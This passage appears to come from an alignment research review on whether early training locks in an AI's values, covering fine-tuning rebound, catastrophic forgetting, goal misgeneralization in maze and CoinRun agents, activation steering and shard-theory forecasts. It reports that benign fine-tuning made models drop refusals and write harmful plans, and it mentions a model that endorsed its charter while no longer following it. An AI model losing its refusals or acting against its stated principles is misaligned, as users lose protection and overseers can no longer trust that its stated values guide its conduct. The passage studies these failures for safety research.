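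Let $\pi^+$ be the probability that the model will give an aligned answer and $\pi^-$ the probability that it won't. Let $a_i$ be the probability of starting with word $i$ among aligned answers, $b_i$ the same for the others, and $p_i$ the word's frequency in the new data. In the simplest version of their theory, which ignores how learning about one word affects another, the change in alignment is proportional to

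$$\pi^+\pi^-\left[\pi^-\sum_i b_i^2 - \pi^+\sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i\right]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the rebound, and they don't depend on the new data. The last term is the pull of the new data.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and always starts them with the same word, while its other answers start with any of ten words equally often. The rebound is then $0.1 \times 0.1 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.89$. If the aligned answers also start with any of ten words equally often, the rebound is only −0.08. A value learned from narrow examples should therefore be easier to overturn.

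Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety examples, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. When compared at the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster. This happened whether the second stage taught unsafe answers or used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

Rebound occurred in both directions. Models trained to misbehave quickly returned to normal after training on harmless answers, however long the bad training had lasted. Both theories can explain this, because the models had also behaved normally before the bad training.

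A third stage of training distinguishes the theories better. After reversing the original training, Huang and colleagues picked checkpoints whose scores had returned to about the starting level and repeated the original training on them. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This was true of safe answers, positive and negative reviews, and broad misbehaviour that had developed from training on a narrow task. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain why models with similar scores relearned at different speeds.

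Like the speech models that relearned a forgotten language, these models had lost a behaviour but could recover it with little retraining. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning with limited data and did not measure the two forces directly. The researchers present the results as consistent with their theory.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Later training can also remove what an agent learned earlier without being designed to. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities while a network learns a new task. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes less of it than supervised fine-tuning.

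In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their other abilities. They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers, measured as a KL divergence. A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models.

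In the image experiment, a network received a handwritten digit and had to answer with any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Reinforcement learning rewarded whichever correct answers the network already tended to give. Supervised training imposed one arbitrary choice of correct labels, which often required a larger change in the network's answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training with the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

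Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Two of their tests of forgetting measured safety. In most cases, reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised training when they removed its penalty for departing from the original model, so they attribute the advantage to on-policy data, which the model generates itself as it trains. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data.

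In their simple mathematical model, on-policy training preserved the old behaviour better than imitation only when the learner had separate peaks of probability for the old and new behaviours, because it could then move one peak and leave the other alone. When the learner had a single peak, which had to move from the old behaviour to the new, on-policy training lost slightly more of the old behaviour than imitation did.

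*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar model with two peaks. When imitation uses only new examples, the best fit gives the old behaviour no weight, since no example shows it. The on-policy learner can keep the old behaviour, but its target includes that behaviour. This setup is a reasonable model of learning a new skill, but it doesn't cover a reward that penalises the old behaviour, which is the case that matters for lock-in.

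Much of reinforcement learning's supposed advantage may also come from poorly chosen settings for supervised fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated some of the earlier comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches for supervised fine-tuning. In a tool-use task, these changes lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In one of the experimental setups from Chen and colleagues, supervised training then matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that the model learned the new task less well. Joshi and colleagues reduced the batch size too, which gives the model more updates from the same data.

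Other findings also cast doubt on a simple rule. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do similar damage while a model has learned only a little of the new task. With more training, supervised fine-tuning reorganised the model's internal circuits, while reinforcement learning mostly kept them. Yet the reinforcement-trained model's outputs had moved further from the original model's, the reverse of what Shenfeld's rule would predict. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a model forget problems it is still training on, and that these losses offset much of what the model gained. It also found that shuffling the examples reduced lasting losses in all six settings it tested, so order matters in supervised fine-tuning as well.

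If reinforcement learning does preserve more of a model's earlier values, it would preserve unwanted values as readily as good ones. Demonstrations may work better for removing an unwanted value, and they can also change a preference that rewarding the model's own choices rarely affects.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In most studies of forgetting, the closest thing to a value is refusal of harmful requests, and harmless training can weaken it quickly. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model how to rob a bank, and it refused. After 200 updates on 1,600 ordinary examples from Alpaca, it began to write a plan. The same amount of training on school mathematics left the refusal intact.

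Researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. In one model, it rose from 24.3% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning on general instructions caused most of the harm, while fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions usually had little effect. Updating all of a model's parameters weakened refusal more than updating only a small set of added parameters.

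A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but no longer refuses. To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations at the last word of the request, the classifier still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.8% of the time in every version, including the most compliant.

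The change appeared slightly later, at the last position before the model starts to answer. There, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal, and to 87% in the others. Models that had become more compliant had lost more of this separation.

Some change at this position is normal, because this is where fine-tuning teaches the model how to begin an answer. A control classifier for the length of a request also got worse there, but its decline tracked the loss of refusal much less closely. Cao and colleagues note that a classifier can detect information in the activations without showing that the model uses it. Even so, information about harm remained after the behaviour that had depended on it was lost. Similarly, the charter model still endorsed its charter after it had stopped following it.

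### Traces of the order of training

*Fresh in memory* used classifiers to show that a model can retain a record of when it learned something. Each of six fine-tuning stages taught the model facts about a different group of famous people (16,000 people in total), with a made-up name in place of each real one. Afterwards, the average activations for the six groups lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

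A group's position on the line mostly reflects how recently the model trained on it, not when the model first trained on it. Training on one of the groups again in a seventh stage moved that group to the recent end. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it further toward that end, so the position partly reflects the amount of training.

Further training weakened the trace but did not remove it. The researchers mixed all six groups together and trained the model on them for another 30 passes, with no reward for keeping the groups apart. A classifier could still tell the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, down from more than 90% but above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to erase a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

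This is path dependence, with no evidence of lock-in. The facts about the first group did not compete with those about the last, and the model had no reason to favour either in a decision. After further training, the model could correctly report which stage an unfamiliar name came from about 80% of the time. This shows that it can learn to use the trace, but doesn't show that the trace had guided its behaviour all along. A locked-in value would have to show in an agent's choices, for example if the agent kept walking to diamonds after adequate training on rubies.

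### Matching the later training

These experiments are hard to interpret mainly because it is unclear what counts as adequate later training. A fair test needs later training that matches the earlier training in strength, amount and breadth.

The strength of later training depends partly on how clearly the new data favours the other value, as the two kinds of preference data showed, and partly on the size of the updates. With the usual optimisers, multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates roughly measures how far a stage can move a model. By this measure, Bhatia's fine-tuning on WildChat was about 13 times as strong as the DPO stage with opposing answers, and about 270 times as strong as the SimPO stage. DPO still overturned the model's neutrality on abortion, which is good evidence that the neutrality was weakly held. SimPO's smaller effect is much weaker evidence about how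 firmly the model held its earlier values, because it may only reflect the small size of the updates.

The fresh model in a reversal test is also a check on whether the later training is strong enough. If that model doesn't acquire the new value, the later stage was too weak to show whether an earlier value can be overturned. Researchers should also try several learning rates, since Joshi's results show that a modest change in settings can make the same method look either destructive or harmless.

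A measure of the amount of training should count only the examples that bear on the value. WildChat has about 27 times as many examples as the set of opposing answers, but few of them concern abortion or immigration. Pretraining is harder to match because it is so much larger than any later stage. An experiment could instead teach both values after the same pretraining, in stages of equal size, to separate the effect of coming first from the effect of having more data.

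The breadth of training matters because a value applies to many situations. If an agent learns to seek diamonds in a hundred kinds of maze and then rubies in one, it may keep seeking diamonds in the other 99 simply because it was never trained to seek rubies there. Narrow training may also produce a value that is unusually easy to reverse, as in Huang's experiments. Both stages of training should therefore cover equally varied situations, and the final test should use situations that neither stage included.

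One value may also be easier to teach than the other, as opposition to the death penalty was. The experiment therefore has to teach each value first in half of the runs and use the same training method in both stages. If the first value prevails in both orders, the likely cause is that it was taught first. None of the experiments on opinions, refusals or forgetting described above combines all of these controls.

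## Predicting an agent's values from its reward history

If rewards shape an agent's values in a regular way, someone who knows the rewards should be able to predict what the agent will pursue. Udell wrote in *Shard Theory* that the theory's proponents aim to forecast particular values from an agent's reinforcement schedule, meaning which situations bring it rewards. His rough forecast was that a simple agent will pick up many proxies for the reward.

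### The coin and the cheese

Knowing what an agent was rewarded for is not enough to predict its values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it in testing, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

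*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline that moved right and jumped at random. This difference may mean that the agents didn't ignore the coin completely, or the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in a square region at the top right. Agents trained with larger regions more often found cheese elsewhere later, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to pursue them anywhere. A 5-by-5 region also spans a fifth of the width and height of the largest mazes, yet an agent trained with it still often went to the corner. The CoinRun result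 would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of how much variation agents needed in the mazes.

A forecaster also has to know which features a network picks up easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes usually relied more on shape, although both teams trained convolutional networks with PPO.

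### A network that wanted more than cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project supervised by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the inner workings of one of Langosco's maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The team then put cheese anywhere in the maze and looked at runs with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 such runs. Otherwise it often headed for the corner, and in some mazes it reached neither.

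Three distances helped predict whether the agent would get the cheese. It was more likely to get it if the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. A statistical model with all three distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Distance from the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

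The team also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations) about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. In another experiment, they recorded the difference between the activations with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. These results are good evidence that the network contains a cheese-seeking influence that researchers can change without ruining its ability to walk through mazes, but they don't show which rewards built that influence or when.

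### How the predictions fared

Members of Turner's team each wrote down predictions during the project. Turner invited readers to make their own before seeing the results in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The team's first account of those results, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), mentions several of the team's expectations, which had mixed success.

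The team had predicted from shard theory that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for the number of steps, whereas an agent that only discounts delayed rewards should care about steps alone. The first analysis found the effect. In a later analysis, Peli Grietzer called the evidence weak because leaving out this distance did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also checked 13 networks that had trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The effect had the expected direction in nine, was zero in three and was reversed in one.

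The team also expected the agent to go for the cheese more often when the decision square was near the corner, since that resembles the situations in which it had earned rewards. The first analysis found the opposite, but Grietzer later judged that result to be a statistical artefact. The team had also expected the agent to have a corner goal and a cheese goal, and for a while dismissed runs that fitted neither as exceptions. Turner tried steering the agent with a single activation before writing down a prediction.

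The strongest result is that cheese is more attractive when it is near the corner. This fits shard theory's claim that a motive is most active in situations like those that reinforced it, but it was not hard to guess. One reader, starting from the idea that the network had probably learned to go up and to the right, gave it a 90% chance. The same reader gave only a 35% chance to the decision-square effect, which the team had wrongly expected.

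Readers disagreed more about how many goals the network has. One gave an 80% chance to a single goal that the network plans towards, and another gave 60% to several goals that depend on context. The results favour several goals, as Udell expected. Still, Grietzer allows that a simpler account might work, such as one in which the agent values being near the corner and gets a fixed bonus for cheese.

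Most of this explained the agent's behavior rather than forecasting it, because the team chose its distances partly by watching videos of the agent. The 13 networks offered a better test because they differed in the size of the region where the cheese had been placed in training. A forecaster could have predicted how the pull of the corner would change with that size. The fitted coefficients show no clear trend, although one might expect the pull to weaken as the region grew. The coefficient was −1.94 for a region of 3 by 3 squares and −1.73 for 15 by 15. These numbers are rough because each comes from about 550 mazes, and Mini and colleagues warn against relying on their size.

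### Reflexes in a more complicated game

The maze agent had little need to plan around intermediate goals. In 2025, researchers looked for more general goal-directed reasoning in an agent trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent had about 5 million parameters and trained for a billion steps. It earned rewards for achievements such as gathering materials and making tools, many of which depend on earlier achievements. Simple classifiers could predict its next achievement from its activations, but no better than from the raw game observation. Changing the activations in the directions the classifiers had found did not give the agent a new goal.

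Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as killing cows, and copied the weights that had changed most into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copy. They concluded that the agent had reflexes for particular goals that could be partly redirected, but no general reasoning that they could direct at a goal of their choice. If so, a forecast for such an agent would be a list of shards, few of which might be broad enough to count as values.

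The CoinRun and maze experiments vary where the rewards are, and the Craftax experiment varies what the agent is rewarded for. None of them gives two agents the same rewards in opposite orders.

### Forecasts from a list of goals

Brown and Young did vary the order. Their forecasting method replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $w$, one for each colour or shape. An object with features $\phi$ has the value

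$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how easily the network learns each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. Simulated training on a goal $g$ changes $w$ until that goal's value reaches a target, $1/\tau$. If training runs to completion with no other object in the maze, the result is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1/\tau - V(\phi_g)}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi_g$$

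Training order can affect an agent's values when two goals share a feature. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, training changes only the values of the features present, every value starts at 0 and the target is 1. Training on a red diamond sets red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross then has a value of 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to red and cross. The red diamond ends at 1.25 and the red cross at 1. Reversing the order swaps these two values. If the goals share no feature, all four features end at 0.5 in either order.

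The simplified model therefore predicts that an agent will prefer its first goal when the goals share a feature. If training continues until the agent reaches a goal that appears alone 98% of the time (log-odds of about 3.9), it should choose the first goal in about 73% of the mazes where it reaches either one. Real networks learn some features more easily than others, which could strengthen or reverse this preference.

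The full method used one set of 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tried. This result comes close to meeting Udell's standard, though only for objects in one kind of maze. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training order, because a version of the method that left out order did nearly as well.

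The method also gives no support to lock-in. If the old goal $d$ is present while the agent trains on $g$, and $P_g$ and $P_d$ are the agent's chances of choosing each, then

$$\frac{\partial P_g}{\partial V_d} = -P_g P_d$$

so training lowers the old goal's value for as long as the agent sometimes chooses each object. But the simulation follows the exact gradient, so its agent can't miss a better reward through bad luck.

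Every red or black object served as both a first and a second goal, so the experiment includes 28 pairs of different goals trained in both orders. The goals share a colour or shape in 16 of these pairs. But agents trained in opposite orders finished on different goals, so recency may explain some of the differences between them. The 96 two-stage agents started as copies of only 12 first-stage agents. A chance event in one agent's first stage would have affected all eight of its copies, so the copies are not eight independent runs.

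### An experiment on the order of rewards

A better experiment would use two objects with no shared colour or shape, say diamonds and rubies. All agents would first practise on a neutral object until they could walk through mazes. Otherwise they would form the first value before they could navigate well and the second afterwards. Half the agents would then train on diamonds followed by rubies, and half in the opposite order, with only the rewarded object in each maze. Each stage would end after the same number of rewards, so that agents received the same total for each object.

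The final phase would be the same for every agent. Both objects would appear in every maze, with a reward of 1 for a ruby and 0.5 for a diamond. Researchers would repeat the experiment with the rewards swapped, in case one object is easier to learn about. They would measure each agent's preferences before and after the final phase by switching learning off and placing both objects equally far from the agent in new mazes.

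Let $p_1$ be the share of tests in which agents trained on diamonds first choose the diamond, and $p_2$ the share for agents trained on rubies first. The effect of order is

$$o = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right]$$

A positive $o$ means the earlier goal has the advantage, and a negative $o$ means the later goal does. If the shares are 80% and 60%, both groups prefer diamonds, but $o$ is 0.49, so coming first still helped.

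If the share varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment needs about 63 agents per order, each with its own seed, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% significance level. Testing each agent in more mazes can't make up for having fewer agents. With 3 million steps for practice and for each later stage, 126 agents would take about 1.5 billion steps, not much more than the single Craftax agent took.

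### Paired agents

Suppose the agents that started with diamonds still choose them after the final phase. To find out whether they lacked experience of rubies or failed to learn from it, researchers could make two copies of each network at the start of the final phase and train them on other agents' recorded experience. One copy would get a record with few ruby visits, and the other a record from an agent that had found the rubies. If only the second copy switches to rubies, the original agent's choices had kept it from getting the experience it needed to switch.

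Both copies learn passively, so the general difficulty of passive learning can't explain a difference between them. A fresh network should also train on the ruby-rich record. If it doesn't learn to seek rubies, the record is too weak as training data for the test to be informative. The experiment needs an algorithm that can learn from another agent's behaviour, which rules out ordinary PPO. Unlike Nikishin's buffer transplant, this design gives different data to copies of the same trained network.

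The final check is whether the agents can learn to seek a new object as fast as agents without the earlier diamond and ruby training. The table gives the predictions for the version in which rubies give more reward.

| View | Learning from own choices | Learning from ruby-rich record | Learning to seek a new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order has no lasting effect | Both groups end with the same preference | Both groups end with the same preference | Normal |
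| The latest training dominates | Agents trained on diamonds last keep them longest | Both groups switch to rubies | Normal |
| Existing motives steer experience | Agents trained on diamonds first keep choosing them | They switch to rubies | Normal |
| Early training damages the network | Agents trained on diamonds first keep choosing them | They still choose diamonds | Slow |
| The early value itself is locked in | Agents trained on diamonds first keep choosing them | They still choose diamonds | Normal |

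Primacy bias, as Nikishin uses the term, belongs in the row on damage. Running the experiment with both 1 and 32 updates per step would test for it.

Shard theory most naturally predicts the row on steering, at least for an agent too simple to understand its own training. But steering protects whichever motive is stronger when the agent begins to choose freely, and after a full stage of rubies that could be the attraction to rubies. Shard theorists would have to say beforehand how much ruby training it takes to displace the earlier motive, and researchers could test their answer by varying the length of the second stage. The latent-variable model already makes the definite prediction that, with no shared features and no spillover between them, $o$ should be zero before the final phase begins.
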